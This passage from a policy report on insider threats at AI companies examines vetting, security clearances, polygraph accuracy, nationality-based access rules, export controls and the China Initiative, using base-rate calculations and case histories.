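One company took away her access to the secret, and the other would have if she had told it about the threat. Dismissing the colleague added little protection beyond cutting off his access, and it taught everyone who saw it to keep quiet. A defender of the punitive policy could fairly point out that an employee under threat is a danger however honest she is, and that the company must act fast, but it can do so only if it knows about the threat.

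### Do employees who feel supported do less harm?

Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, have studied a broader version of this idea called positive deterrence, which means managing people so that they want to protect the organisation, in addition to using the usual rules and monitoring. Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016), in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, began with three incidents in which disgruntled insiders did deliberate harm. They scored each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, closeness to colleagues, and perceived organisational support, meaning how far employees believe their employer values them and cares about their wellbeing. Support was negative in all three incidents, engagement in two, and closeness to colleagues in only one, so two of the insiders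 got on fairly well with their colleagues while betraying their employer.

The team then surveyed members of an information-sharing group for insider threat professionals in August 2016. They received 23 usable responses, with one person answering for each organisation. They asked how supported and how fairly treated employees felt, and how often employees committed computer-related theft and sabotage. Each additional point on support was associated with a misbehaviour score about one point lower (slope −1.04, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). The link with fair treatment was weaker, at −0.35.

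Both results were statistically significant, but they are weak evidence. Only 22 per cent of the respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. The respondents were guessing how their colleagues felt, and the same person supplied both scores, so someone who disliked his employer might have scored it badly on both. Theft and sabotage could also make managers harsher, which would produce the same correlation with the cause reversed. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot generalise from their sample and have not shown that support causes better behaviour.

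The researchers also built a computer simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 employees. Around 150 were disgruntled at any time, and 0.2 per cent of those did serious harm each year, which comes to about six incidents in 20 years. When the researchers halved the rate at which employees became disgruntled and raised the recovery rate by 50 per cent, incidents fell by half. This result follows largely from the assumption that harm comes from disgruntled people. Few of the insiders in Carnegie Mellon's collection of real cases showed signs of being disgruntled. Support might still matter to many of those who showed no signs, but the simulation cannot show this.

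A later article, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, argues that the evidence is already strong enough for organisations to act on. It cites a follow-up survey in which practitioners worried that heavy controls would damage trust, productivity and staff retention. It advises pairing each control with something that makes it fairer. For example, penalties for breaking rules should come with a confidential grievance procedure, and investigators should look for evidence that clears an employee as well as evidence against her. These precautions are sensible and cost little enough to be worth taking on modest evidence.

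None of this research covered employees under threat from a foreign state. Feeling supported might still make someone like the engineer in California more willing to believe the promise in the handbook. Researchers could test part of this by asking staff at companies with different policies what they would do if a relative called with such a story.

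## How much can vetting reveal before access is given?

An organisation can vet people before hiring them by checking their history, finances, ties and conduct. Vetting is good at exposing lies about the past, and it can find debts or foreign connections that somebody might exploit. It is much worse at finding spies, who are so rare that most of the people a test flags are innocent. Most known insiders also began to do harm only after they were hired.

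### What a company can check

An ordinary check covers identity, the right to work, criminal records, education and past jobs, according to Martin and Mercer. Some employers also look for debts, psychological problems or links to criminals and foreign agents. In the United States, an employer must get an applicant's written consent before buying a background report on her, and must show her the report before rejecting her because of it.

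Such a check can catch an invented doctorate or an old fraud conviction. But Williams would probably have passed it, and so would Ding, whose first known message to a recruiter in China came after Google hired him.

Personality tests add little. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour, but many narcissists are loyal employees. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on where insider risk comes from "flimsy" and think practitioners are still struggling to find reliable warning signs.

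A company cannot buy the deeper check that the US government uses for security clearances. The government grants clearances to people who need classified information for their work, and normally only to American citizens. These requirements exclude most staff at an AI company.

### What a security clearance adds

An applicant for a clearance starts by filling in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86. Its subjects include relatives and associates, foreign travel, drug use, unpaid debts, alcohol problems, some kinds of mental health treatment and misuse of computers, according to ClearanceJobs' *What type of information is requested on a security clearance application (SF-86)*. The Office of Personnel Management expected about 470,000 people to complete the form, taking an estimated 150 minutes each, according to its *Questionnaire for National Security Positions, Standard Form 86 (SF 86)*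 (2023).

One question covers close or continuing contact, over the past seven years, with any foreigner to whom the applicant or her partner is "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) describes these bonds as somewhat subjective. A father abroad plainly counts, but a researcher she met at a conference three years ago who still messages her every month may or may not.

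Investigators then compare the answers with official records, and for higher clearances they talk to colleagues and neighbours. They may also interview the applicant and ask her to explain anything on the form. An official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance.

Adjudicators across the executive branch apply the 13 guidelines in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent. They cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Each guideline lists facts that may disqualify an applicant and facts that may excuse her. The adjudicator is supposed to weigh the good and bad together, considering how long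 ago something happened, how old the applicant was and whether somebody could use it to put pressure on her.

Under the guidelines, adjudicators must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security", so an applicant doesn't get the benefit of the doubt that a defendant gets in a criminal trial. The government has in effect chosen to turn away some loyal people to keep out a few dangerous ones.

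Vetting also depends on applicants telling the truth about themselves, as the guidelines acknowledge. Benjamin Bishop evaded it for a time by reporting his Chinese lover under a man's name. But a deliberate lie on the form can be enough to disqualify an applicant, and investigators can often prove a lie when they could not prove an intention to spy.

### Foreign ties and money

Under Guideline B, on foreign influence, a relative or friend abroad counts against an applicant only if the contact creates a heightened risk of manipulation, pressure or coercion. Adjudicators consider which country is involved, whether it is known to target Americans for secrets, and whether the applicant has property or business interests there. She can answer that the contact is casual, that she is unlikely to have to choose between the two countries, or that her ties to the United States are deep enough that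 she would resolve any conflict in its favour.

Applicants can sometimes resolve concerns about their foreign ties. In June 2017 the Pentagon told one applicant who needed access to sensitive information that their ties to Afghanistan were a concern. The applicant asked for a hearing and won (Department of Defense, 2017).

Guideline B is the part of the system best suited to assessing whether an employee could be compelled, because it covers what others could do to her as well as what she wants. But deep American ties are better evidence that she has no divided loyalties than that she would resist threats. An engineer who has lived in Ohio for thirty years and feels wholly American may still give in if police abroad arrest her brother.

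Prompt reporting of foreign contacts, requests or threats counts in an employee's favour. When a problem emerges with someone who already holds a clearance, adjudicators must ask whether the person reported it voluntarily, answered truthfully and sought help. The propulsion engineer whose parents were visited by a foreign officer would therefore help her case by reporting the visit. She could still lose her clearance, because the adjudicator also has to consider suspending it in the meantime, and any remaining doubt counts against her.

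Guideline C, on foreign preference, changed more than any other when the current guidelines took effect in June 2017, according to ClearanceJobs' *New Dual Citizenship Guideline Security Clearance Eligibility* (2017). Under the old rules, using the rights of a foreign citizenship could disqualify an American. Now, having or using a second nationality is disqualifying only if it conflicts with American interests or the person tries to hide it. An applicant who reports a second passport she has through her mother should have little trouble, but she may be refused if she leaves it off the form or enters the United States on it.

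Guideline F covers money. Debt worries adjudicators because a person who can't pay may be tempted to sell secrets, and because it can be a sign of gambling or drinking. They are more lenient if the debt came from illness, divorce or redundancy and the person is repaying it. Unexplained wealth is also a concern, since it may be the proceeds of spying. This guideline works better for a civil servant on a known salary than for an AI researcher whose shares are worth millions.

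### Continuous vetting

Until recently the government reinvestigated people with clearances only every five to ten years, so someone who went bankrupt a year after an investigation could keep their access for years before anyone asked about it. Continuous vetting replaces that cycle with automatic checks. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* explains that these checks cover criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records, and can run at any time while a person holds a clearance. When a record turns up, staff check whether the alert is valid and serious enough to pursue. If so, investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator may help the employee sort out the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

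The change is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of government vetting that began in 2018. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA was continuously vetting about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. Contractors' staff must still update their questionnaire every five years, under a policy DCSA (2026) announced in May.

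Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told Congress on behalf of its audit office that the planned finish for the rest of the reform had slipped from 2026 to 2028, largely because of delays to a new computer system. The Pentagon first expected to have that system running in 2019. By 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the older ones, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. People in national security posts are already enrolled in an intermediate version of continuous vetting. Among staff in "public trust" posts, who could damage confidence in the government but not national security, 54 per cent were enrolled by June 2026. The Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform, rates progress on managing risk as "Poor" in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

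Faster checks have also created a lot of work. By Czyz's figures, alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Between April and June 2026, the number of alerts waiting for a full follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

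*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security dealt with over 500,000 alerts in a single quarter. The department rated 92 per cent of them low-risk and 2 per cent, or about 10,000, high-risk. Most alerts probably concern debts and arrests, and the figures do not show whether any led to a spy. LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new posts.

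DCSA is trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that it then brings to a human, according to an official quoted in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This may shorten the queue, but it can't add information that the databases lack.

### Reliability programmes for nuclear work

The Department of Energy applies the same 13 guidelines to people who need access to special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. For the most dangerous jobs it adds a second layer, the Human Reliability Program (10 CFR part 712), which covers, for example, people who work on nuclear explosives or have access to enough material to make one.

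These people need a clearance before they can join the programme. Every year a supervisor reviews their conduct, a doctor examines them, and managers and security officials go over the results. They also undergo psychological evaluation and random drug and alcohol tests, and must report changes in their own condition and worrying behaviour in others. The armed forces run a similar Personnel Reliability Program for those who guard, maintain or control nuclear weapons. Under that program, a course of strong painkillers can be enough to take someone off duty temporarily.

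A clearance decision is mostly about whether a person will keep secrets. A reliability programme also checks whether they are currently fit to do the job, since a drunk or desperate technician could cause a disaster without wanting to help another country. Such a programme would probably not detect a healthy, sober employee who had agreed to sell documents.

One of its rules would suit an employee under threat. A supervisor who doubts someone's reliability must take her off sensitive duties at once, but this is a precaution and not in itself a reason to cut her pay or benefits. An AI company could adopt this rule for the few people able to copy its model weights. Compulsory medical and psychological examinations would be harder to justify in a private company, and some good researchers would refuse them.

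### Why most people who fail a test are innocent

Suppose an organisation has N employees, and a share p of them are spies. This share is the base rate. A test flags a share s of the spies (the detection rate) and a share f of everyone else (the false-positive rate). It therefore flags psN spies and (1 − p)fN innocent people. Dividing the flagged spies by everyone flagged, so that N cancels, gives the share of flagged people who are guilty:

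ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 (0.1 per cent) are spies. Its vetting test catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent people, which would be remarkably good for any method of judging character. The test misses one spy and flags the other 4, along with about 50 of the 4,995 innocent employees. Only about 7 per cent of the people flagged are spies.

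The next table varies the quality of the test, still with 5 spies among 5,000 staff.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 100% | 1% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Perfect detection would barely make a flag more reliable, whereas cutting the false-positive rate by 90 per cent would make it about six times as reliable. The test could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 1,250 if a flagged person is to be as likely guilty as innocent. The example also assumes a high number of spies. If the company had only one, fewer than 2 per cent of the people flagged would be guilty.

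A flag still raises the chance that an employee is a spy from 0.1 per cent to 7 per cent. That justifies looking further, quietly and at modest cost, but not dismissing anyone, because a company that dismissed all 54 flagged employees would lose 50 loyal ones and still have a spy.

A second test can work very well if it is independent of the first. Suppose the company gave those 54 people another test with the same error rates. It would flag about 3 of the 4 spies and, on average, 0.5 innocent people, so about 86 per cent of those flagged twice would be spies. But real checks are seldom independent. An employee with elderly parents in Shanghai may raise concerns about foreign contacts, foreign travel and money sent abroad, all for the same innocent reason. An investigator who counts these as three separate warnings will be far too suspicious of her.

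### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. Some American agencies use it to screen staff in sensitive posts. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private companies from using it, with exceptions that include some government contractors.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined 57 studies of polygraph accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, in which examiner and subject both knew what would count as a lie. Screening questions are vaguer. An honest scientist asked whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may be unsure whether a past conversation counts. The council concluded that, for people untrained in beating the test, polygraph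 questions about a specific incident could distinguish lying from truth-telling at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", and that screening was almost certainly less accurate.

The council worked out what would happen if 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, took the test. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, which was higher than it thought screening could achieve. An examiner can choose how strong a response must be to count as a failure, and the council compared a low threshold with a high one.

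| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The sensitive setting wrongly fails 16 per cent of loyal employees, so the polygraph is far worse than the imaginary test in the previous example. The strict setting correctly classifies more than 99 per cent of the people tested, but it passes 8 of the 10 spies. The council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening staff.

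The test may also make more errors with some people than with others. The review cites evidence that truthful people can respond in ways that look like lying if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. An employee born in a rival state might fit both descriptions. The council also worried that serious spies could learn to defeat the test, since those they spy for have the motive and means to train them.

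The National Research Council thought laboratory studies were more likely to overstate the polygraph's accuracy than to understate it, because examiners and subjects vary much more in the field. Polygraph practitioners argue the opposite, on the grounds that a real spy has far more to lose than a volunteer in a mock crime, but the Council found no compelling theory or clear evidence to support this.

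The better defence of the polygraph is that it is useful even when its results are wrong. Fear of the test may discourage a spy from applying or an employee from taking documents home. People also confess during the examination to things that no chart could prove. The council accepted that screening probably had some such value. But that value depends on people believing that the polygraph works, and a well-trained spy is among the least likely to believe it. Officials who trust the test too much may also relax other precautions around someone who has passed.

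The council therefore advised agencies that kept the test to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate. The later clearance guidelines similarly forbid officials to take action against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts. An employee under threat might welcome a direct question about foreign officials if she expected help, but otherwise the examiner could easily mistake her fear for guilt.

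### What vetting cannot see

Vetting can miss an applicant's existing ties to a foreign government. James Fondren regained his clearance while he was already writing papers for a Chinese government contact. To stop him, an adjudicator would have had to ask why his business had only one client, then find out who that client was.

Recruitment after hiring is a bigger gap in vetting. Martin and Mercer say that most known insiders became active after they joined, and they consider deliberate infiltration less common. Planted insiders may be better at avoiding discovery, so their true share could be higher. Even so, a perfect check on the first day would have found nothing in most of the known cases.

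Continuous vetting closes part of this gap, but only for events recorded in the databases it searches. It can detect a bankruptcy in Virginia within days. A foreign security officer's visit to an employee's father at home leaves no American record, and neither does a recruiter's flattering message. A programme could learn of such contacts from the employee, or perhaps from daily monitoring of her work activity if she begins to take files.

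Records held abroad are hard to check. An American employer can ask a foreign university to confirm a degree, but it can't make a foreign police force or bank answer questions, and a hostile state that does answer may lie. Asking may also reveal to that state's intelligence service that one of its nationals is about to get access to something valuable.

An applicant from such a country may therefore have an empty file either because she has nothing to hide or because investigators cannot see her records. Investigators can partly make up for this by giving more weight to her years in countries whose records they can check, but a student who arrived two years ago has little such history. An employer that counts every gap against the applicant, as the clearance system tends to, will reject people mainly for where they grew up, which is close to rejecting them for their nationality.

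## Should nationality count when access is decided?

American law already makes nationality count in defence work, and export rules extend it to some jobs at AI companies. Beyond what the law requires, nationality is a poor basis for deciding who may see a secret. It is evidence of risk, because some governments have more hold over their own citizens than over other people. But a rule based on it would probably exclude a great many loyal employees for each spy it stopped, and it would miss spies with an acceptable passport. It could also make the remaining foreign staff afraid to report a threat.

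### The case for a nationality rule

In January 2026 eleven Republican senators asked the US energy secretary to ban Chinese nationals from the national laboratories, according to *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), a statement from Senator Tom Cotton's office. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, a government programme that applies AI to science. In their letter, which MeriTalk quotes, they argued that Chinese nationals were arriving faster than the department could vet them and that vetting might miss ties to the Communist Party. They added that even staff with no such ties could "be compelled in one way or another by the regime".

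The point about compulsion is the strongest because better vetting does not address it. A check may correctly find an engineer honest, but it cannot stop the police from pressuring her father. Chinese citizens are more likely than their colleagues to have parents or a flat in China, and to visit the country, where officials could stop them from leaving. An employer that knows little about each person's ties might reasonably use citizenship as a rough proxy for them. Xu Yanjun, for example, generally chose targets with connections to China.

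Restricting access by nationality would affect many people. Between September 2021 and August 2024, 28,028 Chinese nationals, 1,608 Russians and 304 Iranians visited Energy Department laboratories, according to the Washington Free Beacon. A June 2026 letter released by Senator Mike Lee's office (2026) counts about 1,900 short-term visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025. These figures measure opportunities for theft rather than theft itself. Senators Lee and Cotton introduced a bill to restrict access in March 2025, but Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it in June 2026, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026).

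Supporters can also point out that the government normally gives security clearances only to Americans. If frontier models matter as much to national security as officials now believe, guarding them less strictly than missile drawings seems odd. But citizenship only lets a person apply for a clearance, which still requires an investigation. The government can also fill most defence jobs with citizens, which would be much harder for AI companies.

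### When showing a file counts as an export

Export law already forces some employers to consider nationality. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Upadhyay (2026) warns in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that it can happen through routine work even if no information leaves the country. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa opens a controlled chip design at her desk in Texas, her employer has exported it to China and may have needed a licence first.

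Each licence application covers one person and includes her résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that she will pass the technology on. Until they decide, the company must keep her off the work. Companies can release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). The separate rules for weapons technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are harsher and include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals.

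These rules do not closely match how much leverage a foreign state has over an employee. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum count as "U.S. persons". A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore see the chip design without a licence even if her parents and brother live in Beijing, while her colleague on a work visa needs one even if his whole family moved to Toronto years ago.

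Export rules can suddenly affect an AI company's staff. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order locked out foreign staff even though nobody had accused them of anything. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, officials acted after learning of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

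More such orders may follow. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Companies that use the models would also have to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a deemed export could occur if an internal tool automatically passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

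### How much does nationality reveal?

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, of whom 500 are Chinese nationals, and that one in 1,000 of the Chinese nationals would give secrets to a foreign state, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else. Nobody knows the real rates, and assuming a tenfold difference is generous to supporters of a ban. On average, the company would have 0.5 spies among its Chinese nationals and 0.45 among its other staff. Excluding all 500 Chinese nationals would remove slightly more than half of the expected spies, but it would also exclude 999 loyal employees for each spy removed.

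That calculation, which might still tempt a company with secrets worth billions, leaves out how foreign intelligence services would respond. If a company barred Chinese nationals, a service that wanted its secrets would put more effort into targeting its other employees, and would have plenty to try. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, was born in Chicago. Dongfan Chung, who spied for China while working on the space shuttle, was a naturalised American. Peter Williams came from Australia, one of America's closest allies.

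These cases prove that citizenship does not guarantee loyalty, but citizenship may still be relevant. Herbig's study cannot settle whether it is, because it covered only Americans. A useful study would compare how often citizens and foreigners with similar access abuse that access, but none of the evidence here does so.

### The China Initiative

The closest thing to a test of whether nationality should count is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It organised the search for spies around one country, though it was a campaign of prosecutions and not a rule about access.

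The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) reports that by September 2021 prosecutors had charged 12 people at universities and convicted four, without producing evidence of espionage or stolen secrets in any of those four cases. Outside universities, they had obtained four convictions or guilty pleas in 16 prosecutions for economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Some of the remaining cases were still open, and a jury convicted Xu two months later.

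*Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by APA Justice, a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists, reproduces a count of 24 academics and government scientists. The cases against nine of them ended in dismissal or acquittal. The group also noticed that the Department of Justice had removed several of the failed cases from its online list.

Many of the academics were charged with hiding Chinese jobs or funding, not with passing on secrets. Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, had not disclosed part-time work for a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him of fraud in September 2022 (Thomas, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*, 2022), and an appeals court overturned his remaining conviction, for a false statement, in 2024. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after what he called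 371 days of "living hell" (Axios, *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*, 2022).

The programme's name may have led prosecutors to pursue weak cases against people of Chinese origin. Margaret Lewis, a law professor interviewed in The China Project's *Calls to end ‘China Initiative’ intensify after Anming Hu acquittal* (2021), found it unsurprising that a "China initiative" examined people for their origins. An earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, is consistent with her explanation. It sampled 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015 and found that Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as others. If investigators need less evidence to charge people who have Chinese names, more of those cases should collapse. But the study inferred race from names, and the paper acknowledges that the disparity might have benign causes.

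### What suspicion does to trust

Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States about how they felt after these prosecutions, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), published in PNAS in 2023. Seventy-two per cent felt unsafe and more than a third felt unwelcome, according to *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023). Sixty-one per cent had considered leaving the country and 45 per cent avoided applying for federal grants, according to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy.

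Frightened or angry scientists may have been more likely to answer, which would push these figures up. Scientists who think about leaving may also never do so, and most China-born scientists in the United States intend to stay. Still, departures rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably account for some of the rise.

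The 45 per cent matter most to an insider threat programme. Grant applicants have to declare their foreign ties, and prosecutors had charged scientists over such declarations, so avoiding grants was one way to avoid the risk of being charged. The engineer whose brother was questioned might likewise keep quiet if she believed her employer already suspected her because of her passport. No survey has asked scientists whether they would report an approach, but people who feel unsafe are probably less willing than others to do so.

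### Qian Xuesen

The United States drove out Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist who then built missiles for China. He had come from China to study in 1935 and later helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He held a security clearance during the Second World War, and in 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

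In 1950 the FBI accused him of having belonged to a Communist group in the 1930s, which he denied. The army withdrew his clearance, which ended much of his research, and he decided to go back to China. Customs officers seized his papers and immigration officials detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation, but in effect put him under an exit ban for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in 1955, around the time China released a group of captured American airmen.

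The following year Qian took charge of China's new missile research academy. China fired its first ballistic missile in 1960 and launched a satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official during the affair, called Qian's expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

No public evidence shows that Qian spied for China while he worked in America. His accusers objected to his supposed politics more than his nationality, though a citizen could not have been deported. China might have built missiles without him, since its first one copied a Soviet design. But if he was loyal in 1950, the attempt to protect American secrets from him gave China his knowledge and twenty more years of his work.

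### Where AI researchers come from, and whether they stay

AI companies depend on foreign researchers much more than most defence laboratories do. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The Economist traced the careers of almost 4,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. The table compares its results with those from 2019, some of which come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

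| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 50% |
| Took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 12% |
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 32% |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 37% |
| Stayed in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | about 33% | 68% |
| Returned to China, among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad | 12% | 28% |

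About 35 per cent of the conference's 2025 authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one. The conference isn't a perfect sample, because Chinese academics have strong career reasons to publish there, while American companies keep more of their best work secret. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, a list that includes marketing and design staff, 15 per cent had a degree from a Chinese institution. A Chinese degree also doesn't establish nationality, since some holders are now American citizens.

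Researchers who have settled in America mostly stay. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 authors from the 2019 conference who had Chinese first degrees and were then at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

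Supporters of tighter rules could answer that even ten in 100 is a serious leak. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes some of the best freely available models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that researchers who return take "tacit knowledge" with them, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. But restrictions might drive more researchers to leave. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China, according to Kahn.

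China can also do well without returnees. Among DeepSeek researchers whose careers the Hoover Institution could trace, 53.5 per cent had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Simon (2026) argues that shutting out Chinese students and researchers weakens America's supply of talent more than it harms China. The figures support that view for broad bans, but they are less relevant to a rule covering the twenty people who can copy a company's model weights, because few researchers would emigrate over a job that hardly anyone has.

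### What discrimination law allows

An American employer that is cautious about foreigners may break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids discrimination by citizenship status or national origin in hiring and firing. Its ban on citizenship-status discrimination protects Americans, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, but not workers on temporary visas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects workers, including visa holders, from national-origin discrimination. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that preferring citizens does not by itself violate Title VII, although it may violate an older civil rights law, Section 1981. A company that accepted French and Indian engineers but refused all Chinese ones would risk a national-origin claim.

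Both main laws make exceptions for national security. The immigration law lets an employer insist on citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII lets an employer turn away someone who fails a security requirement, such as a clearance, that a statute or executive order attaches to the job. In each case the requirement has to come from the government, so an AI company cannot create the exception by deciding that its work is dangerous.

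Employers have often misread export rules as permission to hire only citizens. Aero Precision, a gun manufacturer, considered only citizens and permanent residents because of ITAR, although refugees and people granted asylum have the same right to see the technology. The Justice Department made the company train its staff and accept monitoring. The department also stressed, in a settlement with a staffing company over discriminatory advertisements, that export rules do not change an employer's duties under the immigration law. As recently as March 2026, it closed an investigation of a manufacturer after the company promised to correct its incomplete description of who counts as a U.S. person.

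Companies can also discriminate against American workers. In 2026 the Justice Department penalised a company whose AI-written job advertisements asked only for people on certain visas. It was the department's eighth such settlement since it revived a campaign to protect American workers in 2025. The safest course is to choose the best candidate first, then check separately whether she needs an export licence for the specific work.

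### Positions in between

An employer could judge each person's exposure to pressure, as the foreign-influence guideline for clearances does. ITAR offers a model in its rules for foreign companies that receive American defence technology. These companies need not reject an employee for nationality alone, but can screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their agents or nationals. An employer that judged people this way might clear a Chinese engineer whose relatives have all emigrated but reject an American who owns a factory in Shenzhen.

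Anyone who regularly phones a parent who is a national of the country concerned has "continuing contact" with its nationals, so the test, applied strictly, would exclude nearly the same people as a ban. Employees also have less reason to describe their families truthfully if the answers can lose them a promotion. State law is another obstacle. In California, an employer that buys a report on a candidate from an outside investigator must explain the inquiry and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can prevent foreign-influence checks, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

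Alternatively, a company could apply its strictest controls to a role, whoever holds it. If nobody can copy the model weights on their own, an employee's nationality matters much less. Such a rule would also have applied to Williams, whom few people would have singled out. However, it burdens everyone in the role, including the great majority whom no foreign state will ever approach, and it cannot control what they remember. It also does not replace export licences.

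Just Security proposes combining the two. Most staff would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would have their foreign contacts reviewed, and the few able to move model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies government help with vetting, so officials could withhold sensitive evidence and send the company a recommendation. But employees could not easily challenge evidence they had not seen. If the recommendations regularly went against people with parents in China, ambitious researchers from such families would soon learn which jobs were closed to them.

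The House proposal for the national laboratories would ban nationals of hostile states but let the energy secretary grant waivers when the benefit of access outweighs the risk. The secretary would probably grant very few, because an official may lose her job for approving a future spy, but nobody will blame her for turning away a physicist who would have been loyal.

Access controls based on role are the best starting point, because they work against a bribed American as well as a threatened foreigner. A review of foreign contacts is worth adding for the few people who could do the most damage, provided it leads to a plan for protecting them as often as to a refusal of access. Nationality should decide access only where export law requires it. If ITAR keeps a Chinese engineer out of a weapons evaluation, her manager can tell her that the law is the reason and give her work that counts as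 much towards promotion.

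## How well can monitoring pick out a spy among ordinary employees?

Monitoring works best against an employee who goes looking for secrets outside their own work. When Google tested its detection system on 15 volunteers who did this, ten investigations a day caught three or four of them. Monitoring is much weaker against someone who steals the material they handle every day, and it cannot record what an employee remembers or tells a friend.

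### What companies record

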